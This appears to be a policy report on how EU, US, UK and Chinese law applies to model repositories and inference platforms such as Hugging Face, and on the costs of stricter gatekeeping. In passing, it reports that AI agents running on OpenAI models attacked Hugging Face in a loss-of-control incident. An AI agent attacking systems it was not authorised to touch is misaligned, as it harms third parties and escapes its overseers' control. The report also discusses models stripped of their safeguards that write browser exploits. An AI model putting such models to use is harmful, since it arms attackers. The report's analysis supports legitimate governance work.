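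The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) bars governments from imposing a general duty on platforms to monitor what users store. A platform may still scan uploads voluntarily, and if it does so in good faith, it keeps its exemption from liability for illegal content that users upload.

A report counts as knowledge only if a careful host could tell from it, without a detailed legal examination, that the content is illegal. A report of a photograph of child abuse would meet that test, but a complaint that a model has a backdoor or could help someone attack a company usually would not, so the host could leave the model up without losing its protection.

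The DSA also requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the wider risks of their services. Gorwa and Veale note that GitHub reported only 11–12 million in August 2023, and they expected Hugging Face to be well below the threshold. It probably still is, with 18 million registered users worldwide, although visitors without an account count too. The DSA measures risk by audience size, which makes sense for posts, but one developer may download a model and use it to build a service for millions of people who never visit the repository.

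The protection is less certain for an inference platform. If a customer uploads a model and the platform stores it, the DSA's protection probably applies. But a platform that chose the model itself would struggle to claim that it is only a host, because it is not storing the model at a user's request.

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, normally the company that developed it and put it on the market. Since August 2025, new models have needed technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations are presumed to pose "systemic risk", and their providers must also test them, reduce the risks, secure them and report serious incidents. Providers of openly licensed models are exempt from most of the documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. The European Commission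 has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026 and can require a provider to withdraw or recall a model.

Hosting a model does not by itself make a repository a provider under the AI Act. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository as the provider. Hugging Face would, however, be a provider of any general-purpose model it trained itself. The Act also has duties for "distributors", but Gorwa and Veale explain that applying these to repositories would conflict with the rules that protect hosts. Although the Act gives repositories no duty to check models, a repository may still have to act against one, because authorities that supervise products can order online platforms to take things down.

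A person who modifies a model becomes a provider, under the same guidelines, if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Suppose the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations and someone removed its safeguards with 10²¹ more. The share would be

10²¹ / (3 × 10²⁵) ≈ 0.003%,

which is about 10,000 times too small. The guidelines are not binding on courts, but by this measure, almost nobody who strips a model's safeguards would have a provider's duties. The threshold uses computing power to measure how much a model has changed, and removing a model's refusals changes its behaviour a lot with very little computing.

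EU lawmakers addressed sexual deepfakes more directly. In May 2026 they agreed to ban AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and to give companies until December 2 to comply. The ban fits a ready-to-run application, such as a Hugging Face Space, better than a file of weights. It is less clear who is responsible when a user writes a Space and Hugging Face runs it on its computers.

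A new EU directive on product liability will make it easier for people harmed by defective software, including AI, to sue. It applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, and exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a business. That exemption should protect most hobbyists who upload models.

### The United States

An American platform's main protection is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Unlike the DSA's protection, it generally continues to apply after the service learns about the material. It does not cover federal crimes or intellectual property claims, and Congress removed some of the protection for sex trafficking in 2018. Under separate copyright rules, a platform keeps its protection by removing infringing material when the owner complains.

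Section 230 also does not protect a company that helped create the information, even in part. A repository that stores someone else's weights has a good claim to protection, but an inference platform has a weaker one because its own computers produce the harmful answer. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that the protection would not cover content an AI generates, but the court did not decide the question.

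American courts also face the question of whether AI models are content or tools. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability case against the chatbot company Character.AI to go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about ideas it expressed. A claim that a platform should have tested a model for a backdoor looks more like a design-defect claim, so Section 230 might not bar it if other courts accept the distinction.

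The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, is the federal law that most directly requires platforms to remove AI-generated content. It was the only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) that December. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including deepfakes, of someone without their consent. Since May 2026, sites that mainly host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

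The Act applies to images, so someone could use its removal procedure to make Hugging Face take down a fake nude that an uploader used to advertise a model, but not the model that made it. The removal duty also doesn't cover an image that a visitor generates and keeps private, because nobody has published it.

A California law due to take effect on January 1, 2027 appears to be the only one in the United States that explicitly addresses model repositories. It bars sites that offer the weights or code of generative AI systems for download from knowingly offering a system that fails to put the required hidden marks in the images, video or audio it makes. Repositories can test for this clearly defined property by generating a picture and checking it for the mark. But people who download open weights may be able to switch off the marking. The law also covers only knowing violations, so a repository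 that never tests its models may face less legal risk than one that does.

Another California law targets companies that keep deepfake pornography services running. If a prosecutor gives a company evidence that it is supplying such a service, and it is still doing so 30 days later, the law presumes that it is acting knowingly. The law could affect inference platforms and server rental firms, although they might argue that Section 230 overrides it.

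California, New York and Illinois have also passed safety laws for the most advanced models. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener) describes these as the three strongest state laws of this kind. Their sponsors called for the pact after reports about how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. California's law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. But it defines a developer by who trained the model, so a platform that only hosts or runs the model has no duty to report under it. Even for developers, a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, which the July attack did not. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), which reviews the year since SB 53 passed, argues that California's choices in applying the law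 will matter well beyond the state.

### Bills before Congress

Three bills in Congress would regulate advanced AI, but none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main power |
|---|---|---|
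| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Set safety standards, block releases and limit the growth of capabilities |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approve each advanced model before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |

The law does not seem to give repositories or inference platforms duties of their own. The clearest evidence is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in a July version that Representative Lori Trahan has since revised. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying, which is what a repository does. But it puts the duties on "frontier developers", the companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The main duties apply only to developers that have revenues above $50 million and have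 spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Someone who strips a model's safeguards at home would be far below both thresholds.

Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face would change little about what the law requires of the platform. If Nvidia had trained a model above the threshold, it would need a safety framework for each of its own frontier models, but not for frontier models that other people upload to Hugging Face.

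The July text could still affect what reaches a repository. It lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a change that may require a new risk assessment. It also counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt. If the models that attacked Hugging Face were above the threshold, that definition would cover the attack. OpenAI would be responsible for responding under the bill, since Hugging Face trained neither model.

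The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which could help a platform in Hugging Face's position recover its costs. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) says the bill would also require incident reports and give the government "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models". One order could be enough to stop a model that only its developer runs, but to stop an open-weight model, the government would also have to reach the repositories and inference platforms that offer it.

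Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to Targeted News Service, so Congress has had little time to consider it. The bill's emergency power would start almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start.

Other proposals focus on developers. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. The bill would also require the largest developers to report incidents and preserve forensic records, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators want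 civil and criminal liability for the "makers and users" of advanced models. A repository is neither a maker nor a user, though an inference platform might count as a user.

Federal law could also limit what states do. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. California's rule for repositories might have survived because it arguably concerns distribution rather than development. The three newer bills would leave stronger state laws in place.

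### Britain and China

Britain has the most direct law on harmful models. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI model designed to generate child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Because the offence covers possession, a repository that found such a model and kept it would be taking a serious legal risk. The offence depends on what the model was made or adapted for, so it does not cover a general image model that someone could misuse.

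The same Act lets the government authorise AI companies and child protection groups to test whether models can produce such images. Without authorisation, a platform that ran this test might commit a crime if the model produced one, so a repository cannot simply add this kind of behavioural testing to its upload checks.

Britain's Online Safety Act applies to services on which users can come across content that other users have uploaded, which probably includes model repositories. Covered services must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps against the most serious kinds, and remove illegal content when they learn of it. This goes further than the DSA, which requires risk assessments only from the largest platforms. A private inference service usually falls outside the Act's duties if its customers cannot share anything with each other.

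China places more of the responsibility on platforms. Its 2023 rules for generative AI apply to companies that offer it to the public, including through an API. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. If a user breaks the law, the provider must restrict or suspend that user's access and keep records. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

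China's AI rules exempt developers who do not offer a service to the public, and they do not clearly cover a repository that only distributes weights. But a Chinese repository such as ModelScope has duties under broader internet laws. It must look for and remove banned content that users post, verify users' identities before they publish, and keep network logs for at least six months. These laws give officials much of the information that would help trace a misbehaving agent. They also cover political speech, so the same records can identify government critics.

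### Duties by platform and country

The table leaves out duties that most businesses have, such as reporting a leak of personal data. It also leaves out the extra duties of a platform that trains its own models.

| Platform | Remove on notice | Look proactively | Identify customers | Report incidents | Keep records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU repository | Illegal content | No general duty | Only businesses selling to consumers | Suspected crimes that threaten life or safety | Moderation decisions |
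| EU inference platform | Illegal material that customers store | No general duty | No | Serious security incidents, if it counts as a cloud provider | No general duty to keep prompts |
| US repository | Intimate images; copyright | No | No | Child abuse material it knows about | Reported material, for a year |
| US inference platform | Copyright, for stored files | No | No | Child abuse material it knows about | Reported material, for a year |
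| UK repository | Illegal content | Yes, in proportion to risk | No general duty | Child abuse material | Risk assessments |
| UK inference platform | Few duties unless users can share content | Same | No | Same | No general duty to keep prompts |
| Chinese repository | Banned content | Yes | Yes | Banned content; serious cyberattacks | Network logs, for six months |
| Chinese inference platform open to the public | Banned content, and correct the model | Yes | Yes | Illegal content and use; serious cyberattacks | Network logs, for six months |

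In the EU and the United States, the law requires almost none of the monitoring that would help most against misbehaving agents. OpenAI and Anthropic collect usage records mainly by choice, and a competitor can legally keep no prompts. The reporting duties concern illegal material or attacks on the platform itself, so an inference platform that noticed a customer's agent attacking another company would often have no specific duty to warn the victim.

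### A stripped model that breaks no law

Suppose a researcher tells Hugging Face that someone has uploaded a version of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed, and shows that this version will write working attacks on a web browser. The model card describes it as a research tool, and nothing suggests that the uploader intends a crime.

The researcher has shown that the model is dangerous but not that it is illegal, so the report doesn't give Hugging Face the kind of knowledge that would end its protection under EU law. The uploader probably used too little computing power to become a provider under the AI Act. Z.ai, which made the original model, may have duties as its provider, but it can't delete someone else's copy. In the United States, Section 230 would probably protect Hugging Face if it left the model up, and it also protects good-faith removal of material that a platform considers objectionable.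 British law would not require removal either.

Only China would be likely to force a decision, at least if a company offered the model to the public as a service. A Chinese national standard calls for such a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of test questions that it should not answer. The stripped version of GLM-5.3 that refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in its uploader's tests would almost certainly fail, although the Chinese test uses different questions and gives much more weight to political content.

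Evidence of intent could change the answer in Europe. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise supplying programs designed or adapted primarily for hacking, if the supplier intends them to be used for that. Britain's Computer Misuse Act has a similar offence, which also covers suppliers who believe a program is likely to help commit a crime. An uploader who advertised the same weights as a way to make ransomware would be much closer to breaking these laws. A model's legal status can therefore depend on its description, which the uploader can quickly change.

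Without such evidence, Hugging Face has to decide under its own content policy, which bans models *designed* to produce malicious code. The DSA requires it to apply that policy carefully, objectively and proportionately, with regard to users' rights. If it removes the model, the uploader can demand reasons and appeal. If it keeps the model, the researcher can also complain. Either of them can take the dispute to an outside body if they are in the EU. That body would have to work out what "designed" means for a model made by removing another model's refusals, and its decision would not be binding.

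## What would stronger gatekeeping cost openness, and who would hold the power?

The law leaves cases like the stripped GLM-5.3 to the hosting platform, so Hugging Face could be much stricter. It could test capable models before publishing them, gate more of them and refuse some. People would then lose some of the benefits of open weights, and whoever controlled access would gain a lot of influence over AI.

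### What people do with open weights

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by 25 companies in July 2026, urged the US government to avoid premature restrictions on open models. Huang co-wrote it, and Hugging Face was one of the first to sign. By early August the letter had 235 signatories, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

The letter's economic argument is that open weights let a business use a capable model without training its own or paying the highest prices. It can also keep its data in-house and avoid depending on one supplier. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* points out that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, so they had a commercial interest in the outcome. Google and OpenAI, which do sell such access, signed later.

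Local control matters most where nobody sells a suitable model. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market. Its licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. In East Africa, farmers photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone, even without a signal. A long review before every upload would be hard on small projects like these, although reviewers would have little reason to test a cassava model for hacking ability.

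Researchers also need weights. Most of the experimental backdoor detectors read a model's weights or activations, so nobody could have developed them through a service that returned only text. According to the letter, closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". The July attack on Hugging Face supports this, because the agents ran on OpenAI's closed models and OpenAI did not act on its own early warnings. But much of the research on backdoors used small models, so a rule that restricted only the most capable models would not affect it.

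In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), a researcher who builds such models, includes a more political reason for openness: doubt that any one group deserves to govern so powerful a technology. That doubt applies to a strict repository as much as to a closed developer.

In its *2024 NTIA Response* (2024) to the US government, Hugging Face also argued that neither cost nor secrecy was likely to keep the best models in a few hands, citing a report that the software company Databricks had trained a competitive language model for $10 million. If Hugging Face is right, gatekeeping can delay the spread of a capability but not prevent it.

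### How long the delay is now

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones by taking an open-weight model's score on a general index and finding the first day a publicly available closed model matched it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Closed developers may have had equally good models in private before one became public, so their real lead could be longer.

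The gap in hacking ability seems to be wider. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model's predecessor, GLM-5.2, that summer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. The two groups used different tests, so the figures do not show that the gap has widened again since the summer.

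The case for stricter gatekeeping is based on these numbers. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can restrict access, watch for misuse, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses those options when it releases the weights. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but by August anyone could download GLM-5.3, which almost matched it at attacking Chrome.

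A repository that wrongly holds back a harmless model for a month can still release it, but it cannot recall copies of a dangerous model once people have downloaded them. This is a strong reason to test models before publishing them, provided the delay keeps dangerous ones from people who would misuse them.

### Do open models help defenders more than attackers?

In answer to this case, the letter argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack is the best example. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Delangue argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

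Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts that broad access generally favours defenders. His main example is biology, where he worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending a population would take years. Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit from limits on open ones, but Amodei opposes a ban on open weights and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

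Whether open models help defenders more than attackers probably depends on who can act first. If a software company uses an open model to find a flaw before release, it can fix the flaw before any attacker sees the program. Epoch AI tested a situation less favourable to defenders in October 2026. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. The same model would not have helped the defenders much, since they already knew about the flaws and needed to deliver the updates faster.

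AISI notes that the months between the release of a closed model and its open equivalent give defenders time to prepare, but this mainly helps defenders who have access to the closed model. A small hospital may have neither that access nor the staff to use it.

### Four compromises and their costs

**Gating by capability.** Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and none for weaker ones. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that examined Anthropic's position, also thinks regulation should focus on capability and risk rather than openness alone. A capability threshold would exempt the cassava model and most of the other three million models on Hugging Face.

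Someone still has to decide when a model is too capable to host openly. One approach is to judge it by its marginal risk, which Open Future's *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* describes as the risk an open model adds to that from closed models or older technology such as search engines. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the greatest hacking ability of any open-weight model at its release, but far less than the strongest closed American models. Comparing abilities alone understates the added risk, though, because an attacker can remove GLM-5.2's safeguards and run it unobserved. Marginal risk falls once a similar open model is available, so a repository would achieve much less by refusing the second such model than by refusing the first.

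The tests would also have to happen before the weights were published anywhere. Amodei accepts that this requires a worldwide system that includes the Chinese government, and thinks limited cooperation may be possible. Without such a system, a developer whose model failed one site's test could publish it on another.

**Delayed release.** Developers could offer a model as a service first and release its weights later. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) includes staged release among 15 measures from a workshop with GitHub. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 before it released the weights, so there was already an interval evaluators could have used. AISI planned to test the model only after the weights were public, when the results could no longer affect the release.

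If every leading open model waited another 90 days, Raschka's gap would roughly double:

93 + 90 = 183 days.

Defenders with access to closed models would have about six months to prepare instead of three. But businesses and researchers who depend on open models would also be six months behind, including defenders who can't send their data to an outside company. The delay would be much more useful if evaluators and software companies agreed in advance how to use it.

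**Vetted access.** A developer could give weights only to approved researchers. This would preserve some of the scientific benefit, but approval favours people at well-known institutions, and the New Zealand broadcaster might never qualify. A single leak can also make the restriction useless. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved applicants, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. Letting researchers examine a model on the developer's own computers is safer, but then the developer can see their work and decide which experiments to allow.

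None of the main bills before Congress seems to impose duties on the largest hosts. The nearest thing to a detailed proposal for hosts is voluntary guidance from Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, researchers and civil society groups. In 2023 the coalition advised against open release of the most capable models, according to Stanford HAI's *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023). Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) suggested that hosts set up a structured process for handling reports and said they could review some models before publication.

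That review would cover a model's documentation, including evidence that the developer had tested it, and the host would not need to run the model. Only about 2% of models on Hugging Face documented their risks in 2024, so a strict version would stop nearly every upload. Partnership on AI suggests the review only for models that meet specific criteria. It also warns that reviews are awkward for developers who release frequent revisions, and could make a host "a publisher rather than a neutral platform".

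A size threshold would protect small hosts from costs they could not afford. Testing every new upload might cost Hugging Face $6.8 million a year, on the assumptions used earlier. Its annualised revenue is $150 million, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, so the tests would take

6.8 / 150 ≈ 4.5%

of revenue. With the highest false positive rate compatible with Microsoft's results, they would cost $83 million, or about 55%. If the law required such tests of every host, only companies with rich owners could run a large repository. If it exempted small hosts, someone with a dangerous model could use one of them.

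### Would people move to less careful platforms?

A common objection to strict rules is that they may drive users to less careful platforms. Partnership on AI makes a similar point about licences, warning that restrictive terms may drive users to more open alternatives and reduce investment in the safest models. The objection holds only if a less careful platform exists, moving to it is easy, and the strict platform loses something useful when people leave.

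A simple calculation shows how much depends on the number who move. Suppose a lenient platform stops 20% of the people who try to misuse it, so 80% succeed. A strict one stops 60% of those who stay, and other platforms stop nobody. If a share *m* of the misusers leaves when the rules become strict, the share who succeed is

*m* + 0.4 × (1 − *m*) = 0.4 + 0.6*m*.

This is above 80% only if more than two-thirds of them leave. If those who left did 50% more harm than before, as some studies of banned online communities might suggest, strict rules would increase total harm once about 36% of them had left.

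The objection is weaker for repositories than for inference platforms. A repository loses little information when people go elsewhere, because it never saw how they used its models. If a platform stopped nobody while it was lenient, driving misusers away could not increase the number who succeed. An inference platform could lose more, because it may have been watching an attacker's requests and building a case against a group of accounts.

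If Hugging Face required a passport for every download, many honest developers would leave, and the platform they moved to would gain the models, software and convenience that now keep people on Hugging Face. If it held back only a few very capable models, most users would hardly notice.

Large developers can move more easily than their users. Moonshot could publish its next model only on ModelScope, and Americans could download it there. If the US government also stopped Americans from using Chinese models, their best open-weight alternative would be Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka places 177 days behind the closed leaders, about 84 days further behind than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Strict rules would therefore work best if the large repositories in the US and China applied them to the same few models.

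### A chip seller as gatekeeper

Nvidia may soon control the largest repository. In September 2026 it agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, about 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue, and it expects the deal to close in the first half of 2027, if regulators allow it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion* explains that Nvidia dominates the market for AI hardware and wants demand to grow, and that free models give people more reasons to buy or rent its chips.

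Huang promises that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder, keep supporting rival chips and cloud services, and not require developers to use Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia has a good commercial reason to keep this promise because, as Stanciuc notes, neutrality is a big part of why people use the site. Huang also lists safety and model evaluation among the things Nvidia could improve, and Nvidia could easily afford tests that would strain Hugging Face's budget.

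But the promise mostly concerns what people may upload and which hardware they may use. Huang does not say how Hugging Face will rank models in its search results, which hardware it will recommend by default, or who at Nvidia may see its usage records. He also makes no commitment about who will decide on removals, how long the promise will last, or who outside the company could enforce it.

The US Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia's deal for Hugging Face would let it "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use the site to hurt rivals, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Officials have not announced any findings. Nvidia could hurt a rival without banning anything. If software for a competitor's chips worked slightly less well on the site, or models tuned for those chips appeared lower in searches, many developers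 would choose Nvidia without noticing why. The site's records could also show Nvidia which of Hugging Face's 200,000 client companies were trying a competitor's hardware.

Nvidia would have other conflicts of interest as a safety gatekeeper. It is the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models, so its staff would apply the rules to their own company's work and to its competitors'. It would also judge models from developers that buy its chips. A popular model that needs a lot of computing increases demand for those chips, which gives Nvidia a reason to leave the model up even if it is dangerous.

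Pressure could also come from the government. Nvidia needs US permission to export its most powerful chips to China, and officials who wanted a Chinese model removed could hint that this permission depended on it. Nobody has reported such a threat, but Hugging Face on its own has much less to lose from displeasing the officials who grant export licences.

Writing about closed models, Srikumar and colleagues observe that when one company controls several stages of AI, from computing power to distribution, it is easier to hold someone responsible, but outsiders see less and control becomes more centralised. If Nvidia controlled Hugging Face, it would have a similar position in open models, because it would make the chips, train some of the models and run the main site where people find them.

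### Who should define misbehaviour?

For safety-stripped models and models with dangerous abilities, the definition of misbehaviour decides what a platform removes, so it matters who writes it.

| Who decides | Expertise | Incentives | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting platform | Knows its uploads and accounts, but has few people to test models | Wants users and uploads, and fears bad publicity | Its own appeals process, and an outside body in the EU |
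| Original developer | Usually knows the model best | May hide its own model's faults or exaggerate a rival's | Little towards people who use or adapt the model |
| Government body | Can employ specialists and use secret intelligence | Public safety, but also trade and politics | Courts and elections, if it acts openly |
| Independent panel | Depends on its members and their access to models | No sales to protect, but needs a funder | Published reasons, though nobody elected it |

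Developers have useful knowledge but are poor judges of one another. For example, Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 were valuable, but Anthropic competes with the model's maker. A developer can also set conditions in its licence, but these may have little to do with preventing misuse. Lambert notes that GLM-5.3's licence requires a security review from companies with revenue above $10 billion, which would not stop a ransomware gang.

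Governments have the best claim to decide how much danger the public should accept, and bodies such as CAISI and AISI can test whether a model exceeds that level. But a government may define misbehaviour to suit its trade policy or protect itself from criticism. Amodei says that a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would shield US AI companies from competition without stopping criminals. China's test for public AI services, which gives much of its weight to political content, shows how a safety standard can include censorship. A government's definition is safer if the legislature writes it narrowly, in terms of abilities such as attacking computer systems, and if anyone affected can challenge it in court.

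The platform has to make the first decision in most cases, because only it can act within hours. It could quarantine a model for a short, fixed period and ask a government evaluator to measure the model's abilities. An independent panel would be too slow for this but is well suited to appeals, provided it can run the model and order the platform to restore it. Appeals Centre Europe, which hears disputes over social media posts, cannot compel platforms to show it a post or restore one.

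If Nvidia owns Hugging Face, the right to an outside appeal matters more. A developer whose model competes with one of Nvidia's could otherwise lose access to the main repository and have nobody but Nvidia to complain to.
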